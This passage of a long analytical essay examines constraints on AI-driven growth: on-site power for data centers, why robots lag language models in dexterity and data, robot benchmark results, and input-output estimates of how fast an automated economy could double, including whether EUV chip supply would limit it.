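These alternatives cost more than a combined-cycle plant, which costs about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Patel says they can cost as much as $3,500. On-site power also needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs. At the highest price and with the most spare capacity, generating capacity for a one-gigawatt data center would cost about $6 billion.

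That is expensive for a power plant, but an AI company can afford it. The data center costs about $50 billion, and its computing power rents for roughly $10 billion a year. Ignoring fuel and other running costs, even the $6 billion plant would pay for itself if it let the data center open about seven months earlier.

Power is also a small part of the cost of running a chip. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50, which implies that power accounts for about 10 cents of the original cost. An owner who rents the chip out for $2.40 an hour could pay 11 times as much for power before losing money.

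On-site power has technical problems too. The IEA reports that an AI data center's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, faster than most generators can follow. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

Another approach is to use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest days of the year, and some of it sits idle the rest of the time. Patel argues that if batteries or backup plants covered the few hours of peak demand, data centers could use another 20 percent of the American grid's capacity, or about 200 gigawatts. They use 3 to 4 percent of its power today.

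Data centers could also reduce their own demand at those times. A data center that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.6 percent of its working time. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to customers who agree to be flexible. Patel admits that the rules would be hard to change.

### Will these alternatives arrive in time?

Patel and the IEA disagree about how quickly on-site power can grow. Patel expects about half of new data center capacity to have its own power by the end of the decade and says the various technologies together will supply hundreds of gigawatts. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030 and doubts that it is faster for large numbers of data centers while turbines are scarce.

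Only Patel's figure includes solar power with batteries, but that can't explain such a large difference between the two figures. Patel relies on equipment orders, while the IEA also uses satellite images of building sites. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation from June, Kauf (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects for American data centers. According to the April report, only about a fifth of such projects had begun clearing land or building. *The IEA Weighs in* reports an even larger gap for on-site power of all kinds, with 70 gigawatts proposed and 5.6 under construction.

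The satellite images are better evidence of what will be running in the next year or two than of what will be running in 2030, because a developer that orders engines today may not need to clear land until much later. Patel's cost argument is convincing, but even if developers can afford 100 gigawatts of generators, suppliers may not be able to deliver them by a given date.

Although electricity is easier to expand than chipmaking, a shortage of power could hold back many data centers over the next few years. In crowded places such as Northern Virginia, power may be a tighter limit than chips.

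### Permits and neighbors

Some of the wait comes from permits, land access and local opposition, which have little to do with technology. A gas plant needs an air pollution permit, a power line needs a route across other people's land, and local residents may object to both. The IEA reports that applications are straining planning systems and that more communities are opposing data centers, partly because they worry about electricity prices and the environment.

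Generally capable AI could speed up some of this work by writing permit applications, running grid studies and finding routes that affect fewer people. But a 60-day public comment period would still take 60 days, and a council that opposed a project could still vote against it. AI could also help opponents write better objections. A government could remove many of these delays by changing the law, with or without AI.

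Developers can also go where the rules are easier. Patel recommends remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico, and notes that data centers are also growing quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. But Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Builders may need the workers, power lines and gas pipelines that cities have, which would limit how far they can go to avoid opposition.

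The owner of a site with a permit and a grid connection can earn economic rent without knowing how to do anything difficult.

### One route or many

The length of the wait is a poor guide to which kind of equipment will stay scarce.

| Equipment | Approximate wait for a new order | Makers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 5 years | 3 | Small turbines, engines, fuel cells, solar with batteries |
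| Transformer | 2–3 years | Many | Few |
| EUV machine | 2 years | 1 | Repeated DUV exposures, mostly on ASML's older machines |

Large turbines have the longest wait but also the most alternatives. Suppose each way of adding power has a 50 percent chance of growing fast enough by 2030, and any one of them would be sufficient. The chance of a shortage then falls from 50 percent with one option to about 3 percent with five independent options, because all five would have to fail.

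In reality, the options share some inputs. Engines, fuel cells and small turbines all need gas, and nearly every option needs electrical equipment and permits. If there were a 20 percent chance that a shared input held up all five options, the chance of a shortage would be about 22 percent, and adding a sixth option would hardly reduce it. The shared input would become the scarce one, as in the weak-link model.

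One of these inputs could be gallium, a metal used in some advanced power electronics. Candelon and colleagues point out that China refines about 99 percent of it. That gives China a strong position even though refining gallium is much easier than building an EUV machine.

Alternatives such as engines and fuel cells also limit what turbine makers can charge. AI companies could afford to pay several times the current price for power, but they have little reason to pay much more for a turbine than an engine or fuel cell would cost. At Patel's prices, the price of a combined-cycle plant could rise by at most about $2,000 per kilowatt, plus the value of the fuel it saves. Resellers can take part of that increase. Patel says some buyers saw the shortage coming, reserved turbines early and now charge a premium for them.

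ASML has no competitor in EUV to limit its prices in this way. Generally capable AI would probably widen the difference between the two industries at first. AI engineers could help more factories make engines and fuel cells that already work, and help data centers use them, but in lithography they would first have to develop a machine that could replace ASML's.

Every way of adding power also needs people to install it. Construction of a 1.2-gigawatt data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts a year would take more than 400,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple and companies to assemble more of each data center in Asian factories, so that fewer people have to work on site.

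## Why robots lag behind thinking machines

Robots could relieve the shortage of electricians if they could do an electrician's work. In late 2026, AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the best language models couldn't reliably get a robot to put a dish in a dishwasher, even in simulation.

This contrast is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play checkers and take intelligence tests about as well as adults, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. Moravec's explanation was that animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find it slow and hard. A task that feels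 easy to people may therefore need more computation than one that feels hard.

How long ago a skill evolved helps explain why people misjudge robots, but it is a poor guide to which physical skills robots learn first. Robots learned to walk and even do backflips before they learned to use tools, although walking evolved much earlier and so should have been harder for them. Robots could practice walking in a simulator, but learning to handle objects required data that hardly anyone had collected.

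### From camera to motor

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. A general-purpose robot has to work out its own movements from what its cameras pick up. Many humanoids use two AI models for this, one to make a plan and the other to turn the plan into movement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

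Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of a humanoid putting a watering can in a bin on a shelf. A planning model splits the job into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can. For each step, a vision-language-action model uses the instruction and the latest camera images to produce a short series of motor commands, often covering a second or less. After the motors carry them out, the cycle repeats with new images. Meanwhile, the planning model checks progress and can repeat a failed step.

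A vision-language-action model is usually built from a model already trained on text and images, so it can recognize a watering can before it controls a robot. Engineers then train it on movement data, commonly collected through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the images and movements. The model learns to predict what the person would do next. It can also learn from videos of people working, from simulated robots, and from practice on real ones.

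In November 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence reported results from robots that practiced folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso while people corrected their mistakes and a second model scored how well each attempt was going. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how many the robots completed per hour and roughly halved their failure rate.

Robots with different bodies can share some of what they learn. Google DeepMind (2025) found that a humanoid called Apollo could do tasks it had taught only to one two-armed robot. Parada reports that a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

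A general language model can also control a robot without a vision-language-action model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The language model uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the angle of each joint. This works for slow tasks. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that when someone had GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't respond fast enough.

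### A hundred thousand years of data

A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025) compares this with the largest robot dataset reported at the time, which held about one year's worth. The internet is full of text and pictures, but robots need video matched with motor commands, which few people had any reason to record until recently. Collecting the robot data had taken almost a year, so Goldberg calculated that building a dataset the size of ChatGPT's training set at that rate would take another 100,000 years.

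Robot data collection has already sped up a great deal. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data in one year, or over 11 years' worth. In November 2025, Generalist, a robotics startup, had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week, or about 59 years' worth annually. At that rate, closing the data gap would still take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

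Robots may also need much less than 100,000 years' worth of data, because their models have already learned about objects from text and images. As Generalist trained its models on more data, their errors in predicting movements on new tasks fell along a regular curve, much as language models' errors do. Small models eventually stopped improving, while those with 7 billion parameters or more continued. This suggests that collecting more data will keep helping, although predicting a movement more accurately doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish the task.

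Cheaper sources of data have serious flaws. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling an object involves friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

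Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to useful work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages. By the same logic, 100,000 robots working around the clock would close the data gap in a year. Factories already have more than 4 million industrial robots, but a robot that makes the same weld all day produces little new data.

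There are far fewer humanoids. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, and its competitor Counterpoint estimates about 16,000. Most came from Chinese companies. Buyers used them largely for research, entertainment and collecting data, with smaller numbers in warehouses and car plants. If 13,000 humanoids each worked eight hours a day, they could record over 4,000 years of data in a year. But few of them could yet do useful work for that long, so somebody would have to fund the recording as research.

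### Touch

Recording more movements may not be enough if the recordings, like video, leave out the sensations that guide the hand. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He observes that AI learned to recognize speech and images only after engineers had spent many years working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures for people. No comparable technology can record what a hand feels and play it back.

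A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

But she did light the match. Without feeling in her fingertips, she could still see what she was doing and correct her mistakes. Robots can do the same. By November 2026 a robot had tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt with a sense of touch far cruder than a person's. Robots still do much worse at tight fits, where the cameras often can't see the point of contact. A poor sense of touch therefore makes robots slow and imprecise, but this is a smaller obstacle than Brooks suggests, because a robot can work all night. Brooks also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has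 an interest in investors doubting humanoids.

### Hands, batteries and falls

Brooks also argues that hardware holds robots back. Factory robots still mostly pick things up with suction cups or two flat fingers that open and close. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work. The motors, gears or cables must be small enough to fit in or near the fingers, and they wear a little with every grip.

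Robots running Gemini Robotics 2 often fail at manual tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb in 36 percent of attempts and tied a trash bag in 44 percent. A robot with two-fingered grippers succeeded at ordinary picking and placing 74 percent of the time. Picking and placing is easier, so the difference isn't all due to the hands.

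A humanoid also has to carry its own power supply, and the battery of a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, lasts about two hours. Falls are dangerous too. Brooks notes that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy to move in the same way. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size humanoid when it walks. A robot on wheels or bolted to the floor avoids most of these problems, so they matter mainly in places people designed for walking, such as building sites.

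Binder disagrees that hardware is the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. Binder's best example is the split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that some amputees have used to farm and weld. Its control cable passes some of the force back to the wearer's shoulder, but it still shows how much a skilled person can do with a very simple gripper.

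Robots are also cheap enough. Unitree sells the G1 for around $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who cost $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, or in 30 weeks if it worked only a fifth as fast as a person. The calculation leaves out repairs and the cost of the AI that controls the robot.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind's newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, has worked on production lines. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google has not published the number of attempts or how long the work took. In the laboratory, the model picked up pastries with tongs 100 percent of the time, up from 5 percent for an earlier version, but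 folded trousers only 40 percent of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Two reports describe tests of general language models on robot tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, in which real two-armed robots try each of 16 tasks 30 times. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The models practiced each task in five scenes, then tried it in ten new ones, keeping the notes and code they had written.

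| Model | Task | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | Not published | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Putting a block in a bowl, real arm | 20 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot, real arm | 20 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | XDOF's 16 tasks, real arms | 30 per task | 19.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | XDOF's 16 tasks, real arms | 30 per task | 41.2% |
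| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks, simulated humanoid | 100 | 61% |

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model that Artificial Analysis tested got the robot to walk to its goal without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

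Progress has been very fast. In XDOF's earlier tests, models failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into an index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the odds that the leading model outscores a well-known model from 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

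On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, however, the best language model finishes only one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of AI, while a single attempt takes about three minutes and $11.50. Playground projects that if the recent pace holds for a year, the leading model will finish nine in ten, at about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. The recent pace is based on only three months, a short period for projecting a year ahead, and most of the jump came from two models released within eight days of each other.

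The AI currently costs $230 an hour, far more than the robot. If the price of AI keeps halving every six months, as in the figures Kording and Marinescu cite, this model would cost less than $30 an hour to run in about a year and a half. It would still have to work as fast and as reliably as the person it replaced.

### When 99 percent isn't enough

If each step of a job goes right 99 percent of the time, a job with 50 steps succeeds only about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Chip yields compound across manufacturing steps in the same way.

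If the 96 percent at Mercedes-Benz refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, only 66 percent of containers would be free of errors. But a failed grip is easy to retry, unlike most steps in a fab. If the robot notices each failure and retries once, both attempts would fail only 0.16 percent of the time, and 98 percent of containers would be free of errors.

People can deal with the remaining failures if they are rare and harmless. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out. At three interruptions an hour, each taking a minute, one person could look after as many as 20 machines. That failure rate is acceptable for moving packages, but it would not be for handling a mirror that takes ZEISS a year to make.

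### Would general AI make the lag short?

Binder argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. Steering a machine from a distance is itself a remote job, and people can learn it without 100,000 years of practice. So a generally capable AI should be able to do whatever a person can do through a remote-controlled robot, as long as it reacts quickly enough.

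This is a strong argument about control, but it doesn't cover work that people can't do by remote control. If a human operator can't thread a small bolt because the gripper is clumsy and has no touch sensors, better AI won't help until someone builds a better gripper.

Current evidence partly supports Binder. Playground finds that, across 21 language models, models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81). But the newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Playground suggests, without confirmation, that AI companies have begun training them specifically for robots. If so, general skill alone wasn't enough for the latest jump.

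AI is also taking over some of the work of robot engineers. Google DeepMind developed Gemini Robotics 2.5 with help from Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that built simulations from images of real scenes and generated thousands of practice runs. The model also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested fixes. 机器之心 describes one experiment in which GPT-6 Astra turned recordings of a real robot into a working simulation, and another in which it copied a new task from a single video of a person doing it. With generally capable AI, a company could get as much of this work done as it could pay for.

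General capability would therefore help most with the data problem. AI would learn more from each demonstration, so robots would need fewer of them. It would help less with simulating contact, because somebody would still have to measure the friction and deformation of real objects. AI could design better fingers and touch sensors quickly, but testing them would take time. A finger that should last a million grips needs about 23 days of continuous testing at one grip every two seconds. That is short compared with most waits in chipmaking, and a company can test many designs at the same time.

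Making enough robots could take longer. Suppose humanoids had to replace the 400,000 people needed to build 100 gigawatts of data centers a year. If annual production doubled every year from 13,000 humanoids in 2025, it would reach that number in 2030. Production could grow faster, especially once robots help build robots, but each new factory would need its own machines and suppliers.

None of these obstacles seems likely to last for decades after AI reaches general capability. In Bara's example, robots take over physical work 80 years after AI takes over thinking, but this assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing. The same language models now do both, and robot control costs $230 an hour, which suggests a much smaller difference. A lag of several years seems more likely, with easy, repetitive jobs automated first and delicate work last.

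### Where chipmaking needs hands

Robots already do most of the routine handling in a modern fab, so humanoid robots would add little to this work. Hoists on ceiling tracks carry wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next, and a small robot arm in each machine loads them. Fabs keep people away from the wafers because people shed particles.

People still do much of the maintenance. Technicians open a machine, clean it, replace worn parts and tighten bolts to exact settings. In 2024, Lam Research introduced a robot arm that does some of these jobs on its etching machines, though a technician wheels it up to the machine on a cart. EUV machines are already available about 90 percent of the time, so robots that eliminated every stoppage would increase output by at most about 11 percent.

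Robots could help more by building fabs faster. Crews spend much of the construction time laying pipes, welding, wiring and connecting machines. Suppose half of a 30-month project is manual work and robots do it three times as fast. The project would still take 20 months, because the other half, which includes waiting for equipment and testing it, would take as long as before.

Assembling lithography machines is harder for robots because the work involves so little repetition. Ambi's robots learned from 100 million packages, but ASML expects to ship only about 65 EUV machines in 2026, and each model differs from the last. A robot would have to learn from a few examples and avoid expensive mistakes, so robots probably can't do this work until AI is generally capable. Even then, robot hands would not speed up polishing and measuring ZEISS's mirrors, because machines already do both.

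ASML and its suppliers have the best chance to teach robots this work, because they can record their own technicians. But the EUV project in Shenzhen also films its engineers at work, and those videos could one day help train robots.

China may also have more robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that many of the robots that could run Google's software come from China, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. If humanoids became useful on building sites, such a ban could leave American fab builders short of them while Chinese builders had plenty. China could then build fabs faster, but would still need lithography machines for them.

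## How fast industry could grow once AI directs workers and robots

Robots that can do most physical work could also build more robots, along with the factories and machine tools they need. Shortages of turbines, electricians and even lithography machines might then last only until robots had built enough factories to end them. This is the strongest case against the claim that technical difficulty remains a moat, because it can be true even though these things are scarce today.

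*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace those workers. In the third, nanotechnology, or machines built on the scale of atoms, would multiply even faster than the robots, but nobody knows how to make such machines. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and some of its numbers are much better supported than others.

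### Directing human workers

In the first stage, workers carry phones or wear sensors that let an AI see and hear what they are doing. The AI advises each person in real time, looks for improvements to the whole process, and adjusts the plan when one team falls behind. This requires no robots, so it could begin soon after AI reaches general capability.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains to get 12, then round down.

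| Source of the gain | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 times | None given; office workers would change jobs |

The first number is for workers three standard deviations above the average, about one in 700. AI could teach everyone their techniques but could not give everyone their strength or dexterity.

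The estimate for organizations is weaker, because a productive firm may also have better equipment or a better location. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which gives the calculations behind the essay on AGI and industry, uses a much smaller gain. In the American data it cites, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could supply, such as better management. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by about 12 percent, compared with the 200 percent implied by Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

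The number of manual workers could double, but they would need machines. If there are twice as many workers and each becomes twice as productive, effective labor quadruples. In the two-input formula, with labor starting at 60 percent of income, σ at 0.5 and machinery fixed, output rises to only 1.8 times its original level. Increasing that by Binder's 12 percent gives about 2 times, and using Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three instead gives about 5.5 times.

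The true figure could be above 2, because many machines sit idle at night. Binder's model assumes that construction crews work 40 of the 168 hours in a week and that mines operate for 46, so extra workers could use the same equipment on other shifts. Still, the evidence supports a twofold to fivefold rise much better than a tenfold one.

### Ordinary factories before the robots arrive

AI-directed labor would help most in factories that depend on skilled manual work and have spare machine time. Makers of electrical transformers, for example, are short of trained workers. If AI could guide beginners through winding a coil and check the result through a camera, a new transformer factory would no longer need to spend years training people. A company whose main advantage was an experienced workforce could lose that advantage before robots could do any of the work.

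These factories can also improve quickly. One that can test a change in a day can run about 250 tests in a working year, while a fab that takes three months to finish a wafer can run four. Many firms could use the same AI, so competition would probably push them to pass much of the gain on to customers as lower prices.

Chip fabs would gain less, because they already run around the clock and machines do most of the handling. AI could still help them train technicians. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer, cites an estimate that the United States may be short 90,000 technicians, but it doesn't treat the shortage as a lasting obstacle, since some entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks.

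The gains from AI directing human workers would end when people reached their physical limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, describes a world without capable robots in which AI systems direct people's physical work. He expects this to allow an enormous expansion until every worker is working this way, after which further growth would need robots.

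### How quickly robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that once robots could do all physical work, their number would double in about a year, but an appendix puts it at a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's industrial robots took six years, but demand was limited because those robots could do so few jobs. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. This gives some historical support for a doubling time of two years, while the one-year estimate depends more on theory.

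Growth might then speed up as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. They have no trustworthy data for robots, so they base this estimate on how costs fell in other industries as production grew. If the first three doublings took a year each and the growth rate then doubled, the next three would take 18 months in total.

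They also extend the trend to 100 trillion humanoids, about as many as 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power, and get doubling times from a few days to less than a second. Humanoids could not double their number in under a second, so a trend measured over a few doublings is a poor guide to what happens over 30. They warn that slow improvement in a single type of machine or building could hold back the rest.

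### Counting what each industry needs

Binder's estimate has a firmer basis because it starts with data on what factories actually buy. The American government publishes input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the country would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

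*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, together with data on their buildings and equipment. It replaces all human labor with robots and computing, then asks how fast the economy could grow if it consumed nothing and reinvested everything. If every industry grows at the same rate g, its output has to cover three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the goods an industry uses up for each dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. D gives the worn-out equipment it has to replace, and B gives the total equipment and buildings it needs. Only one growth rate balances the equation with every industry producing something. It is the fastest rate the economy can sustain with these production methods.

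The model assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and can work 24 hours a day. Apart from automation, the technology stays as it was in 2017. The table shows how the doubling time changes as the model adds costs and delays. Each row includes the costs and delays from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
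|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Building delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These rates are much higher than today's because a country now has little use for factories it can't staff. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could make its own workers could invest far more, and machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent.

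Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Hadshar's paper, interviewed Binder in July 2026 and summarizes the result as doubling roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The table supports annual doubling only if people consume very little of the output. The claim about regulation has less support because the series' detailed estimate of building delays assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits.

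### Why building time matters

A simplified economy can show how delays slow growth. If its machines and buildings are worth two years of its output, and it reinvests all of that output, its capital grows at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year and doubles in 1.4 years.

Now suppose every machine takes two years to build. The machines that start work today came from the output of two years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−2g). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

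g = 0.5 × e^(−2g)

The solution is a growth rate of about 28 percent a year, which raises the doubling time to 2.4 years. The next table gives doubling times for other delays and for an economy that needs half as much capital.

| Capital needed | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of output | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| One year of output | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

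Halving the capital an economy needs halves its doubling time if machines can be built without delay, but cuts that time by only a third if they take two years to build. AI that made machines more productive would therefore speed up an industry less if its machines took a long time to build.

Binder's table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A fab takes two to three years to build, but Binder notes that the effective delay is only about half the construction time, because much of the material arrives near the end. A fab's effective delay would then be 12 to 18 months, at least twice Binder's average for buildings.

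### The first few years would be slow

Today's economy doesn't have the right mix of industries for such fast growth. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition to that mix, starting from full automation and keeping people's consumption at its present level. Energy output, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double. The second doubling takes about half as long, because by then the economy has many more machine shops and steel mills.

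Investors would need to commit only a small share of today's output. In a simpler version of the model, putting 13 percent of GDP into automated industry doubles total output in about five years. Putting in only 0.1 percent still doubles it in about 12 years, because automated industry grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

The slow start explains some of the disagreement with the Samsung engineer, whose forecast of at most 18.2 percent annual growth in leading-edge chip capacity covers only two to three years. In Binder's model, energy output also takes more than two years to double, even if every plant runs around the clock and construction takes no time.

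The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML make more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years. That target isn't impossibly high, since at 30 percent growth a year ASML would make about 186 in 2030 without generally capable AI.

### Are chips hidden in the averages?

The model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has about 400 industries but can still miss a rare input. Its data on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad industries, so each narrow industry gets the average for its group. In effect, the model assumes that making lithography machines takes about as much plant and equipment per dollar of output as making other machinery. Its tables also describe the United States in 2017, when ASML assembled its EUV machines in the Netherlands and no chipmaker yet used them in volume production. The model does not include the year it takes ZEISS to make a High-NA mirror.

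Robots need chips, so building more robots also depends on chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robots build chip factories, the chips train better AI, and the AI designs better robots. It predicts that, of the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress, the one involving chip production will have the longest delay.

Whether chips would slow everything else depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that basis, one 12-kilowatt server with eight AI chips would replace about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million US workers would take about 1.2 million servers and 15 gigawatts, less than the AI industry was adding each year in early 2026.

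But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, the total would be about 1,500 gigawatts. Patel thinks EUV machines could allow production of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, and at that rate the total would take more than seven years to produce.

At current prices, the central estimate looks optimistic. Binder's server rents for about $140,000 a year, or 54 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. The language model in Playground's robot tests cost $230 an hour, over 400 times as much. That is the retail price of a new model, and if it halved every six months, it would take a little over four years to fall to 54 cents. Binder's pessimistic case raises the cost of robots and computing only tenfold, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

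A reader of the series objected that the most advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck. Binder (commenting as djbinder) doubted this, because chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and an industry can make up for long lead times by starting more production. Binder admitted not having looked into this in detail, and said the problem might be hidden within a larger industry in the data.

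Long build times make it hard to expand production of EUV machines quickly. If a machine takes two years to build and output has to double every year, ASML has to start four machines this year for each one it finishes. In a year when it finishes 65, it would have to start 260 and get mirrors and lasers for all of them. If its suppliers couldn't expand that quickly, spending more would only raise the price of the parts.

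A better answer, from another reader, is that production of older kinds of chips might be much easier to expand. A robot arm could probably use a less efficient chip if electricity were cheap. EUV would then limit the number of robots less than it limits the most advanced AI.

Binder calculates that cheap robot labor would also make it worth reviving production methods from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less equipment, though no method from that time could make an AI chip. Combining older methods with cheaper, shorter-lived machines and no office buildings could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Some of these savings are uncertain, and the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are the AI model Claude's own estimates.

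In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy is the tightest limit among the industries in the tables, but concedes that robots and silicon chips could be tighter limits because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. The estimate of annual doubling is therefore much stronger for steel, machinery and construction than for advanced chips.

### Materials, regulation and demand

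Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of American output. Copper would get more expensive, but aluminum can replace it in many uses. Oil is the exception, since building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

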